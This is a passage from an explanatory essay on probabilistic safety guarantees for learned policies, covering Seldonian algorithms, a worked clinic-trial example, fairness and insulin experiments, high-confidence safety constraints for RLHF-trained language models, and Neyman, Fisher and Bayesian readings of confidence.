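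To choose $\beta$, the method uses data from the safe policy and gives more weight to actions that the candidate policy would take more often than the safe policy does. Starting from the safest value, it raises $\beta$ as long as the estimated harm, plus an allowance for the one case not yet observed, stays within the limit. The safe policy must already try every action sometimes, because a clinic that has only used the default would have no data on the other actions to reweight.

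The main theorem bounds the expected loss by the limit plus a term that depends on how strongly $\beta$ reacts when one calibration example changes. Prinster and colleagues state that the guarantee averages over both contexts (the patients) and calibration data. They consider this natural for judging whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population, but less informative about a single decision. This is a good defence of averaging over patients, which any harm rate does, but not of averaging over calibration data. A hospital that deploys one policy across its whole population has only one calibration set, and if that set was unlucky, every patient is affected.

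Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, define harm differently. In their definition, a treatment harms a person who would have done better without it. This can't be observed directly, because nobody is both treated and untreated. Their simplest method therefore counts every bad outcome under treatment as possible harm. For a new patient, it counts the treated patients in the data who had a bad outcome even though a model rated their prospects at least as highly as the new patient's. It adds one to this count, divides by the number of treated patients plus one, and recommends treatment only if the result is at most the limit. With 199 treated patients and a 5% limit, it recommends treatment only if there are at most nine such cases.

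In a randomized experiment, this keeps the probability of harming the next person within the limit, even if the model is poor. But that probability averages over both the data and the next person, so this is again a guarantee in expectation. Jin and Egami note that the expected number of people harmed among $m$ new ones is therefore at most $m$ times the limit.

The outcomes for the $m$ people all depend on the same data, so the actual number harmed can be far from the expected number. If the clinic treats 10,000 patients after a trial of the 8% treatment, the expected number harmed is 308, which is below the limit of 500, but the actual number will almost always be close to either 200 or 800.

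In an application in the same paper, the policy decided which people should talk to a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, with a limit of 2.5% on harm. It selected 605 of 667 test participants, and the estimated harm rate was 2.47%, compared with 3.92% for treating everyone. The estimate is designed to err high, but its standard deviation was 0.94 percentage points, so this one test does not settle whether this particular policy was within the limit.

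### The case for high probability

One reason to require a guarantee with high probability is that a clinic uses one policy, learned from one data set. Its patients don't benefit from the safer policies that other data might have produced, and treating more patients with a bad policy doesn't average out its excess harm.

The argument also needs the value judgement that a harm rate of 2% in one possible trial does not compensate for 8% in another. If the clinic has promised its patients at most 5%, it cannot answer a complaint by pointing out that it would probably have kept the promise with different data. Anyone who accepts this should want to control the probability of exceeding the limit. Bounding the expected harm rate does so only through Markov's inequality, which is usually far too weak. This reasoning underlies both the work of Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues and the Seldonian framework.

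The value judgement is the easiest part to dispute, because a safety threshold doesn't account for how far a policy exceeds it. Suppose two algorithms each return an unsafe policy for 5% of data sets and otherwise keep the default, which harms 2% of patients. One algorithm's unsafe policies harm 6% of patients, and the other's harm everyone. Both algorithms satisfy the same 95% guarantee, but their expected harm rates are 2.2% and 6.9%. Only the first satisfies the guarantee in expectation, which is surely the right result.

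How much this matters depends on the algorithm. The clinic's rule would adopt a treatment with a 20% harm rate in only about one in 50,000 trials. The data nearly always reveal very harmful treatments, so the rule's failures are mostly mild. In the one-inclusion example, by contrast, failures are rare but disastrous, so $\delta$ alone would describe the risk poorly.

The expected value is also an imperfect measure of severity, because it weighs harm only in proportion to its size. An 18% chance of an 8% harm rate and a 1.1% chance of harming every patient both give an expected harm rate of 3.1%, if the default is used otherwise. Many people would find the second much worse. Fan and Glynn mention a growing literature on risk-averse bandits that uses other measures, such as the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. A clinic can also set several limits, for example at most a 5% probability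 of a harm rate above 5% and at most a 0.1% probability of one above 20%. The severity objection is therefore a good reason to ask for more than a single $\delta$, but not to go back to the expected value alone.

### Many policies, and the price of caution

The claim that only one data set matters does not hold when there are many independent ones. If 1,000 clinics each run their own trial of the 8% treatment, the average harm rate across clinics will be close to 3.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so a health ministry concerned with total injuries can rely on the expected value. If instead one clinic runs the trial and the other 999 copy its policy, the expected harm is the same, but there is an 18% chance that all 1,000 clinics will harm 8% of their patients, because every patient is treated under a policy learned from the same data set.

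About 180 of the 1,000 clinics would still use an unsafe treatment. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit is meant to protect the public budget or each clinic's patients. An advertising company with 1,000 separately trained campaigns and a cap on total wasted spending has little reason to worry about any single campaign.

Another objection is that high-probability guarantees make learners too conservative. Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical question answering, where a filter removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers and the limit applies to the share of false claims among those it keeps. Their method, which has a guarantee in expectation, kept the false share within the target and retained at least as many true claims as the other methods, often many more. One of those methods was Learn Then Test, which has a high-probability guarantee. Prinster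 and colleagues attribute its conservatism to the general inequalities it uses. The reported results are averages over 25 random splits of the data, so they do not show how often a single split exceeded the target, which is what a high-probability guarantee limits.

Part of this caution comes from loose inequalities like Hoeffding's, under which 100 patients can never be enough for the clinic. An exact binomial calculation is less strict. If the clinic adopts the treatment only when at most one of the 100 patients is harmed, the failure probability is at most 3.7% for every unsafe treatment.

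But even the exact rule often rejects safe treatments. It adopts a treatment with a 3% harm rate in only 19% of possible trials, compared with 92% under the original rule. Each wrong rejection deprives patients of the extra cures that the better treatment would have brought, and a harm limit does not account for this loss. Enrolling more patients in the trial eases the tradeoff between adopting harmful treatments and rejecting safe ones. If the clinic cannot enroll more, it has to decide which error is worse.

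A high-probability guarantee is appropriate when one policy will affect many people, a breach of the limit is wrong in itself, and a bad policy would be hard to notice and withdraw in time. A guarantee in expectation is enough when many independently learned policies share one overall limit, or when benefits elsewhere can offset the harm. If failures could be extreme, a high-probability guarantee with a very small $\delta$ is often best, because it also limits the expected harm and takes less extra data than one might expect. If no trial patient comes to harm, the clinic needs 59 patients to adopt the treatment with $\delta$ = 5%, and 135 with $\delta$ = 0.1%. In the second case, its expected harm rate is also at most 5.1%, however bad the failures are.

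## How an algorithm can earn a high-probability guarantee

A high-probability guarantee has to hold for every harm rate the new treatment might have, so the clinic has to build it into its learning algorithm before the data arrive. The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, is a general way to do this. It is named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

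### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

A standard learning algorithm searches for the policy with the best estimated performance. We can't make it safe just by restricting the search to policies that are safe with a probability of at least 95%. A particular policy is either safe or unsafe, so this probability is always 1 or 0. The restriction would therefore allow only safe policies, and the algorithm couldn't apply it without already knowing which policies are safe.

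An algorithm could instead search only among policies that look safe with 95% confidence, given the data, but it may then return unsafe policies much more than 5% of the time. Each unsafe policy has up to a $\delta$ = 5% chance of looking safe, and a search through many policies is likely to find one that does. Thomas and colleagues point out that with $N$ policies, the failure probability can be as high as $N\delta$, which reaches 100% with only 20 policies.

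Their solution is to choose among algorithms instead of policies. The designer of the algorithm tries to solve

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(g_i(a(D)) \le \tau_i\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms under consideration, $f$ measures how useful an algorithm is, and each $g_i$ measures one kind of harm. Each constraint holds with its own probability. If two limits must hold together, the user has to combine them into one constraint. An algorithm that satisfies all the constraints is Seldonian, even if a more useful one exists.

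The framework makes the algorithm's designer responsible for ensuring that the constraints hold. The user, such as a doctor, chooses the limits and the failure probabilities. She also has to recognize harm when it occurs, for example by marking the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, but she doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

### Select a policy, then test it

Suppose the clinic can also restrict the new treatment to certain patients based on their age, weight or blood tests. It then has a huge number of possible policies. The usual Seldonian algorithm picks one in four steps.

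1. It splits the data at random into selection data $D_1$ and test data $D_2$. In the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, 20% of the data go into $D_1$ and 80% into $D_2$.
2. It uses $D_1$ to choose a single candidate policy, which should perform well and also be likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. It uses $D_2$ to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm rate. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate.
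4. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

In step 2, the algorithm predicts the bound the test will produce, given the number of data points in $D_2$. It doubles the usual margin in this prediction because a policy chosen for its good results on $D_1$ will usually do somewhat worse on $D_2$. Without the extra margin, many candidates would narrowly fail the test even though a slightly more cautious one would have passed.

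For the clinic, "No Solution Found" means keeping the default treatment. The framework counts this answer as safe, which is reasonable only if there is a safe fallback. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work for problems that require a new decision. As UMass' *AI Safety* explains, the algorithm needs to be able to give this answer because a user can ask for the impossible, such as two conflicting kinds of fairness or a tiny failure probability with very little data. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every constraint, so the measure of usefulness $f$ has to rule it out.

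### The proof

Let $c$ be the candidate and $U$ the upper confidence bound on $g(c)$ that the algorithm calculates from $D_2$. For any policy chosen without using $D_2$, the bound is too low with probability at most $\delta$, so $P(g(c) > U) \le \delta$.

Now suppose the algorithm returns an unsafe policy. The default is safe, so this policy must be the candidate, and $g(c) > \tau$. The candidate must also have passed the test, so $U \le \tau$. Together these give $g(c) > \tau \ge U$, which means that the confidence bound was too low. Therefore

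$$P\big(g(a(D)) > \tau\big) = P\big(g(c) > \tau \text{ and } U \le \tau\big) \le P\big(g(c) > U\big) \le \delta.$$

The last inequality holds for every possible $D_1$, so it also holds on average over $D_1$.

The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate. As long as the test is correct, the guarantee holds even if the selection step contains a programming error or uses a neural network that nobody understands. A poor selection step only makes "No Solution Found" more common.

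The clinic could therefore use the same test on a policy it bought from a software company, if it has fresh data. Prinster and colleagues object that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that somebody else trained. This is true in the sense that the test can only accept or reject a policy, whereas their method can also adjust it by keeping it closer to a known safe policy.

### What goes wrong when the algorithm uses the data twice

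The proof fails if the candidate depends on the test data, because a confidence bound holds for a policy chosen in advance but may not hold for one chosen because its bound is low. Suppose the new treatment harms 8% of patients, and 8 of the 100 trial patients come to harm. Consider a policy that gives the default to everyone who shares a birthday with one of those eight and the new treatment to everyone else. It would have given the new treatment to about 90 of the trial patients, none of whom came to harm. If the treatment's true harm rate were 5%, the probability of seeing no harm among 90 patients would be only about 1%, so the policy easily passes a test on these data.

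But birthdays have nothing to do with the treatment's effects, and the policy will still harm almost 8% of future patients. Anyone who searches through enough policies can nearly always find one like this. If the clinic tested the birthday policy on 100 new patients and accepted it only if at most one was harmed, the policy would pass about 0.3% of the time.

The problem also arises with a short list of sensible options. Suppose the clinic tests 20 doses, each on a separate group of 100 patients, and every dose harms slightly more than 5% of patients. The clinic picks the dose with the fewest injuries and accepts it if it caused at most one. Each dose has a 3.7% probability of passing, but the probability that at least one of the 20 passes is 53%. If the clinic tests the best dose again on 100 new patients and uses only the new results, the failure probability returns to 3.7%.

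When the list of policies is short and fixed in advance, the clinic can avoid splitting the data by making each test stricter. If it tests each of $N$ policies with failure probability $\delta/N$, the probability that any unsafe policy passes is at most the sum of these failure probabilities, which is $\delta$. This is the union bound. With 27 doses, $\delta$ = 5% and no injuries, the clinic would need 123 patients per dose instead of 59. A rich class usually contains too many policies for this correction, and a separate test set works better.

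### The clinic's stricter rule

If the clinic is considering only one new policy, giving everyone the new treatment, it needs no selection data. It can use all 100 patients for the test, with the exact binomial calculation instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

As before, the most dangerous case is a harm rate just above the 5% limit. If the clinic accepts at most one injury, the failure probability in this case is

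$$0.95^{100} + 100 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037.$$

With two injuries allowed, it would be 11.8%. So for $\delta$ = 5%, the clinic can allow one injury but not two. The table gives the probability that the clinic adopts the treatment under its original rule, this stricter rule, and the corresponding rule for a trial with 500 patients.

| True harm rate | At most 5 injuries in 100 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 16 in 500 |
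|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 98% | 40% | 97% |
| 3% | 92% | 19% | 67% |
| just above 5% | 62% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 8% | 18% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

The stricter rule has a failure probability below 3.8% for every unsafe treatment, counted over all possible trials, not only those that end in adoption. The clinic can get this guarantee with only 100 patients, but it will then often keep the default. A treatment with a harm rate of 2%, exactly as safe as the default, passes only 40% of the time. With 500 patients, the clinic can have nearly the same failure probability and accept this treatment 97% of the time.

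### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

The exact calculation works here because harm either occurs or doesn't. If harm is a quantity, such as the size of a prediction error or the hours a patient spends with low blood sugar, an exact calculation is usually not possible. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if the quantity has known limits, but it may require an impractical amount of data.

Many algorithms therefore use Student's t-test. If $\bar Z$ is the average harm over $m$ test cases and $s$ is the standard deviation of their harms, the upper bound is

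$$U = \bar Z + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a number from a standard table, about 1.66 for $m$ = 100 and $\delta$ = 5%. The bound is often much tighter than Hoeffding's because it uses the variation in the data. However, it is exact only if the data follow a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations is approximately normal under mild conditions, so the bound is approximately right for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind.

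They compared the two approaches on simulated data about job applicants. The algorithms had to predict applicants' ability from résumé quality, and the average errors for two groups could differ by at most 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more often than not. With the t-test it needed about 10,000, and its failure rate over 200 trials was still below the permitted 5%.

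The approximation is much worse for rare harms. If the clinic used the t-test on its 100 patients, it would accept the new treatment with up to two injuries, because the bound for two is 4.3%. The true failure probability would then be 11.8% instead of 5%. If no patient is injured, the standard deviation is zero, so the bound is also zero and the treatment passes, even in a small sample. A treatment that harms slightly more than 5% of patients would have a 36% chance of injuring none of 20.

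Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a practical compromise and note that medical research relies on the same approximations. They ask designers to state their assumptions clearly, and they object to calling such an algorithm Seldonian with the caveat that it applies only to problems with normally distributed averages. A tutorial from Seldonian ML, the website of a software package for building these algorithms, follows this advice and calls its t-test algorithms quasi-Seldonian.

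### Predicting grades for 43,303 students

In the first large experiment, Thomas and colleagues used entrance exam scores to predict the grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university on a four-point scale. To prevent unequal treatment of men and women, they allowed the average overestimate of grades to differ between the sexes by at most 0.05 points. Either sex could have the higher average, so the algorithm tested both possibilities, each with half of the 5% failure probability.

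Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) underestimated women relative to men by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The quasi-Seldonian versions reduced the difference to between 0.01 and 0.03 points, but their overall errors were slightly larger. Adding a penalty for unequal treatment to ordinary regression also worked if the penalty was large enough. A weight of 1 reduced the difference to 0.04, but a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.26, and the user would not have known in advance which weight to choose.

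The algorithms trained 43,303 times, each time leaving out one student and predicting that student's grade. Any two of the training sets were almost identical, so the experiment shows that the method worked on this data set but gives little evidence of how often it would fail on others.

A second experiment was better suited to that question. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. One definition required that the shares of men and women predicted to reach 3.0 differ by at most 15 percentage points. The researchers ran 250 trials for each definition and each size of training set. In each trial, they drew a new training set from the 43,303 students and checked the result on a larger sample of the remaining students.

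The failure rates of the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms stayed below 5% throughout. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair results when data was limited, even under the definitions of fairness they were designed for. The Seldonian algorithms often returned no solution in these cases, and some of their solutions were less accurate. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

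Hoag, Kostas and colleagues later presented software in *Seldonian Toolkit* that lets engineers build such algorithms into their own systems. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* uses the software to repeat the classification task with the same five definitions.

### Insulin doses in a simulator

The insulin experiment tested policies that affect a patient over a whole day. Before each meal, the policy calculates the dose as

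$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR}.$$

The two settings $CF$ and $CR$ have to suit the individual patient. If $CR$ is too small, the patient injects too much insulin, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Thomas and colleagues assumed that a doctor had given a range for each setting, and that the patient used new random values from these ranges every day. They then considered 27 narrower choices of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original combinations. A choice was unsafe if it made low blood sugar, weighted by severity, more common than the doctor's original ranges did.

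With only 27 candidates, this algorithm could use the union bound and test all of them on the same days instead of splitting the data. It estimated each candidate's effects from the days whose random settings fell within that candidate's range, and used a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise. The harm under the original ranges was also uncertain and needed its own bound, so there were 28 bounds, each with a failure probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%. The algorithm returned the passing candidate with the best estimated blood sugar control.

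In 200 trials on one simulated adult, the algorithm never returned a choice that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement with a month of data, often did after about 75 days, and always did after five or six months. The standard algorithm, without a safety test, needed roughly 75 days of data before its failure rate fell to 5%, so in this case the test caused hardly any delay.

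Each trial used new random meals, so the 200 results can count as independent. If the true failure probability were above 1.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 trials would be less than 5%. This is strong evidence that the algorithm met its 5% limit for this patient, even though it relies on a t-test. The researchers repeated the experiment with all ten adults in the simulator, running 32 trials for each, and again found failure rates well below the limit.

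They also tested a case where the right answer was to do nothing. They changed the constraint to forbid any increase in the time spent with high blood sugar, and confirmed that each of the 27 choices would either violate this constraint or make overall control worse. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. In the original experiment, the new policies often increased the time with high blood sugar, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar and the algorithm guarantees only what the user has included in $g$.

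Later researchers extended the framework to other reinforcement learning problems. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), one such algorithm returns policies that are at least as good as the existing policy on several objectives at once. Another, for environments that change over time, combines a policy search with a safety test.

### A language-model version

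A language model is also a policy, since it picks an answer to each prompt, possibly at random. Developers often train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A method called Safe RLHF uses separate preferences for helpfulness and harm to train two more models, a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. The language model then maximizes the average reward while keeping its estimated average cost below a threshold. This does not guarantee that the true average cost is below the threshold.

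*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing guarantee with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the estimated average cost plus a safety margin has to stay below the threshold. The margin is several times larger than a t-test would require, because the language model adapts to the data it trains on. The trained language model then answers a separate set of prompts, 4,000 in the main experiments, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm returns the language model only if the t-test bound on its average cost is within the threshold.

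The proof is the one above, with the assumption that the average score is normally distributed. This assumption makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian by the standard of Thomas and colleagues. The normal approximation is probably good with thousands of test prompts, unless a few very high costs dominate the average. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality would remove the assumption, but it requires a known upper limit on costs.

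The method's failure rate was measured by training a model with about 1.5 billion weights 30 times, with $\delta$ = 0.1 and a cost threshold of 0. Each run used a new data set of 1,000 examples drawn by bootstrap resampling, and the result was checked on a large separate data set. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none was unsafe.

Thirty successes are weak evidence for a small failure probability. If the true probability were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials would be $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, so the result rules out a failure probability above 10% with about 95% confidence. But a method that fails 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of no failures, and one that fails 2% of the time would have a 55% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. The bootstrap samples also came from the same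 underlying data, so they varied less than 30 newly collected data sets would have.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that the safety test never rejected a model. Without the test, the researchers would have obtained the same 30 safe models. The result therefore suggests that the cautious training works at this threshold, but it doesn't show that the test would reject an unsafe model. A harder threshold, at which some candidates were unsafe, would have been more informative.

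In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tested harder thresholds, but ran only one trial at each. They trained a model with about 3 billion weights on 72,000 examples and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at cost thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower numbers are stricter. Safe RLHF produced a safe model at the first three thresholds but not at −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five. This difference is plausible because a method that targets the threshold exactly can easily end up slightly above it, while HC-RLHF targets a lower cost. But as the researchers say, a single trial per threshold cannot show how often either method fails.

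The extra caution did not seem to make the answers less helpful. On 100 new prompts, another language model rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29.

In both safety experiments, "safe" means that the average score from the cost model is within the threshold. The cost model learned from human judgements and can be wrong. If it gives a low score to some kind of dangerous answer, the language model can produce such answers and still pass. The check on separate data uses the same scores, so it will not reveal the problem. More test prompts would make the estimate of the average score more precise but would not correct the cost model's mistakes. People would have to judge a sample of the final model's answers to do that.

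## What the stated probability does and does not cover

Suppose only one of the 100 trial patients comes to harm, so the clinic adopts the new treatment under its stricter rule. That rule accepts a treatment with a harm rate just over the 5% limit in 3.7% of possible trials. This figure is a rate over all the trials that might have happened, so the clinic can't conclude from it that the particular treatment it adopted is safe with a probability of 96.3%.

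### Neyman's reading of confidence

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, rejected this kind of conclusion from the start. His 1937 paper, *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, treats the quantity to be estimated as an unknown constant. He compares it to the thousandth decimal of π, which he didn't know but which isn't random. The probability that this digit lies between two given numbers is therefore either 0 or 1, and the same is true of a treatment's harm rate, which is also a constant.

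A confidence interval is random before the trial, but once the data are in, both the interval and the true value are fixed. Neyman gives the example of a 99% confidence interval that turns out to run from 1 to 2. He asks whether the true value lies in it with a probability of 99%, and answers "obviously in the negative".

In Neyman's view, the 99% justifies always calculating intervals this way, because a statistician who does so will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run, even if her problems are unrelated. He likens her to a casino owner who knows how often the bank will win however the gamblers bet, but who can't tell what they have bet on from seeing where the ball stopped in one game.

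Guarantees for learned policies work the same way, although they often include a second probability that is about the policy itself. *SMC-ES* (2026) presents an algorithm for designing policies that control machines. With confidence at least $1-\delta$, the policy has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of meeting a situation in which it violates a safety constraint or earns less than a stated reward. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how often one fixed policy fails in use, and $\delta$ limits how often the algorithm returns a policy that fails more often than $\varepsilon$.

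### Cases that one can recognise

Ronald Fisher thought that a probability should apply to the case at hand. Fisher (1958), in *The Nature of Probability*, sets three requirements for this. There must be a set of cases with a known proportion, the case must belong to that set, and it must be impossible to recognise a relevant subset, meaning a smaller group that contains the case and has a different proportion. If 51% of births are boys, a registrar can give 51% as the probability that the next birth is a boy. But if the share is higher among first births, and the next birth is a first birth, he has to use the figure for first births.

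*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) shows how badly an overall error rate can describe a case we can identify. In its example, a coin toss decides whether we measure a quantity once with a precise instrument or an imprecise one, and we know which one we used. We want to test whether the true value is zero, with a 5% probability of a false alarm. The natural test raises the alarm when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument we used.

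A different test, with a threshold of 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument and 5 for the precise one, detects more over both instruments together. The precise instrument distinguishes the two possible values so well that its threshold can be high enough to nearly eliminate false alarms. The imprecise one can then have a false-alarm rate of 10% while the average stays at 5%. Cox accepts this test if the only aim is a certain long-run error rate, though he doubts that the aim is sensible. He calls it "surely no good" for learning from the data we actually have. *Cox’s (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) gives a simpler version with two scales, one always right and the other right half the time. Someone who uses each equally often is right 75% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to a person who knows she is standing on the bad one.

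A safety guarantee can have the same flaw. If half of an algorithm's users have small data sets and half have large ones, the algorithm could meet a 5% limit by failing on 10% of the small data sets and almost none of the large ones. A clinic with little data therefore needs a guarantee that holds for data sets of its size. The binomial rule provides such a guarantee because its 3.7% was calculated for exactly 100 patients.

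Robert Buehler turned Fisher's idea into a betting game in 1959. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells it with two players. Peter announces 95% confidence limits, and Paula may bet against any of them at odds of 19 to 1. She sees the same data as Peter and knows no more about the true value. Buehler called a set of possible data relevant if, when the data fall in it, Peter's limits are right more often than stated, or less often, by at least some fixed amount whatever the true value is. If Paula finds a relevant set on which they are right less often, she can bet whenever the data fall in it and be sure of winning in the long run.

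Cousins applies this to physics, where a quantity such as a particle's mass cannot be negative but a noisy measurement of it can. The standard 95% upper limit is the reading plus 1.64 standard deviations. If the reading is below −1.64 standard deviations, the limit is negative and therefore wrong, so Paula wins every bet. Even if she bets on every negative reading, Peter is right at most 90% of the time. The limit is correct for 95% of all readings, but anyone who sees a negative reading knows that 95% is too high for that case.

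In a single problem, the stated probability can be too low for some data and too high for other data. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives an example with two independent observations, each equally likely to be $\theta - 1$, $\theta$ or $\theta + 1$, where $\theta$ is an unknown whole number. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger contains $\theta$ with probability 7/9, or about 78%. If the observations are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both are 3, the interval contains $\theta$ only one time in three.

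Relevant subsets can be hard to spot. In a problem with correlated measurement errors, *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) finds that the obvious subsets, which contain only the most or only the least discrepant measurements, don't meet Buehler's definition over the whole physical range. An approximate calculation suggests that a subset combining both extremes can meet it. Zabell (1992) recounts that a central argument for Fisher's idea rested on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen disproved in 1963. As Casella explains in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, they found data for which the usual t-interval for a mean contains the mean more often than stated. Robinson later proved that this interval has no relevant subset on which it contains the mean less often than stated, so Fisher's mistake was in the harmless direction.

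Pawitan and colleagues argue, against Neyman, that confidence can apply to an individual computed interval when that interval uses all the information in the data, because no relevant subset then remains. Their theorem assumes a continuous measurement, so it would hold only approximately for the clinic's counts. It also doesn't account for anything the clinic may know about the treatment from other sources.

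The clinic can tell when a treatment has passed the safety test, but the trials that pass are not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense. If the treatment's true harm rate is just over 5%, the upper confidence bound is wrong in every trial that ends in adoption, because adoption requires a bound below the 5% limit. If the true harm rate is 2%, the bound is right in every such trial. Paula therefore can't profit from betting against adopted treatments unless she knows how common unsafe candidates are.

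### How many accepted policies are unsafe

Suppose she knows that of every 1,000 treatments that clinics test, 900 have a harm rate just over 5% and 100 have a harm rate of 2%. The rule accepts about 33 of the first group (3.7%) and 40 of the second (40%). So 33 of the 73 accepted treatments, or 45%, are unsafe.

The high-probability guarantee still holds. Only 33 of the 1,000 trials, or 3.3%, led to the adoption of an unsafe treatment. The 45% comes from dividing by a much smaller number:

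$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{unsafe and accepted})}{P(\text{accepted})}.$$

The proof for the safety test bounds only the numerator. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, describes $\delta$ as a tolerance for how often the algorithm can return an unsafe solution. This is correct if we count every run of the algorithm, including those that end with the default.

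The guarantee holds even if every candidate is unsafe. In that case, the rule still accepts 3.7% of those just over the limit, and every policy it accepts is unsafe, so a clinic can't treat a passed test as evidence of safety. A similar situation could easily arise in practice, for example if a company optimizes its policies for profit alone and uses the safety test as a final filter.

A larger trial helps, but only lowers the unsafe share of accepted treatments from 45% to 24%. With 500 patients and at most 16 injuries allowed, the rule accepts 97% of the treatments with a 2% harm rate. Accepting all of them would lower the unsafe share only to 23%, because the rule also accepts 3.4% of the unsafe candidates, and there are nine times as many unsafe candidates as safe ones. To bring the share down to 5%, the clinic would need a failure probability of about 0.6% and would still have to accept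 nearly every safe treatment.

### The probability of safety given the data

The clinic can instead answer its question directly with a Bayesian analysis. This starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible harm rates before the trial, and uses Bayes's theorem to update it with the results. The update gives the posterior probability that the treatment is unsafe, given these data. The table shows this probability for several priors, assuming that unsafe treatments have harm rates just over the limit and safe ones harm 2% of patients.

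| Share of candidates that are unsafe | Posterior after 0 injuries in 100 | Posterior after 1 injury in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 90% | 29% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The posterior depends on whether the trial had no injuries or one, but the guarantee doesn't, since both results pass. However, the rows differ far more than the columns, and the clinic can't tell from the trial which row it is in.

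Neyman gave two reasons why Bayes's theorem is rarely usable. The unknown quantity is usually a constant, so a prior has no meaning in his theory, and even when the quantity is random, its distribution is usually unknown. The first reason doesn't apply to our 1,000 treatments, because each clinic in effect draws one of them at random. Cox notes general agreement on using Bayes's theorem when a random process with known probabilities selected the case. Fisher, a critic of Bayesian methods, likewise held that prior knowledge of the distribution would replace his own calculation. A follower of Neyman therefore can't reject the 45% as a Bayesian opinion. The schools disagree about what to do when nobody knows the shares.

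A regulator could estimate them from records of earlier trials, but a clinic testing the first drug of a new type has no such records. The usual substitute is a prior that looks neutral, but it is less neutral than it seems. Suppose the clinic considers every harm rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After one injury in 100 patients, the posterior probability that the treatment is safe is 96.4%, almost the same as the naive 96.3%. Yet this prior puts 95% of candidates above the limit, more than the 90% in the table's third row, where the probability of safety was only 49%. The difference arises because most unsafe treatments under this prior have harm rates far above the limit, such as 20% or 50%, which the trial easily exposes. To choose a prior, the clinic therefore has to know how many unsafe candidates are close to the limit, as well as what share of candidates are unsafe.

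Bayesian statements have an advantage in Buehler's game. Casella reports that if a posterior comes from a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), no relevant subset exists, not even a weaker kind in which the bias can be arbitrarily small. But sets calculated this way generally lose the frequentist guarantee, which holds whatever the true value is. Suppose a clinic believes that only 10% of candidates are unsafe, as in the first row, and adopts a treatment when its posterior probability of safety is at least 95%. The clinic can then adopt a treatment after seeing up to two injuries in 100 patients, and a treatment with an injury rate just over the limit has an 11.8% chance of passing.

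Casella would give priority to the statement made after seeing the data, then secure whatever frequentist guarantee is still possible. The opposite order seems better for a safety promise to outsiders, because patients and regulators can check a failure probability without sharing the clinic's prior, and a company that wants approval has reason to be optimistic about its own products. The posterior is still worth reporting too, under several priors, so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice of prior.

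### Stopping when the result looks good

Many Bayesians also claim that a clinic can look at the results after every patient and stop whenever it likes. Bayes's theorem uses only the probability of the observed results under each hypothesis. If the clinic's decision to stop depends only on those results, the reason for stopping cancels out, and the posterior is the same as if the clinic had planned that number of patients in advance.

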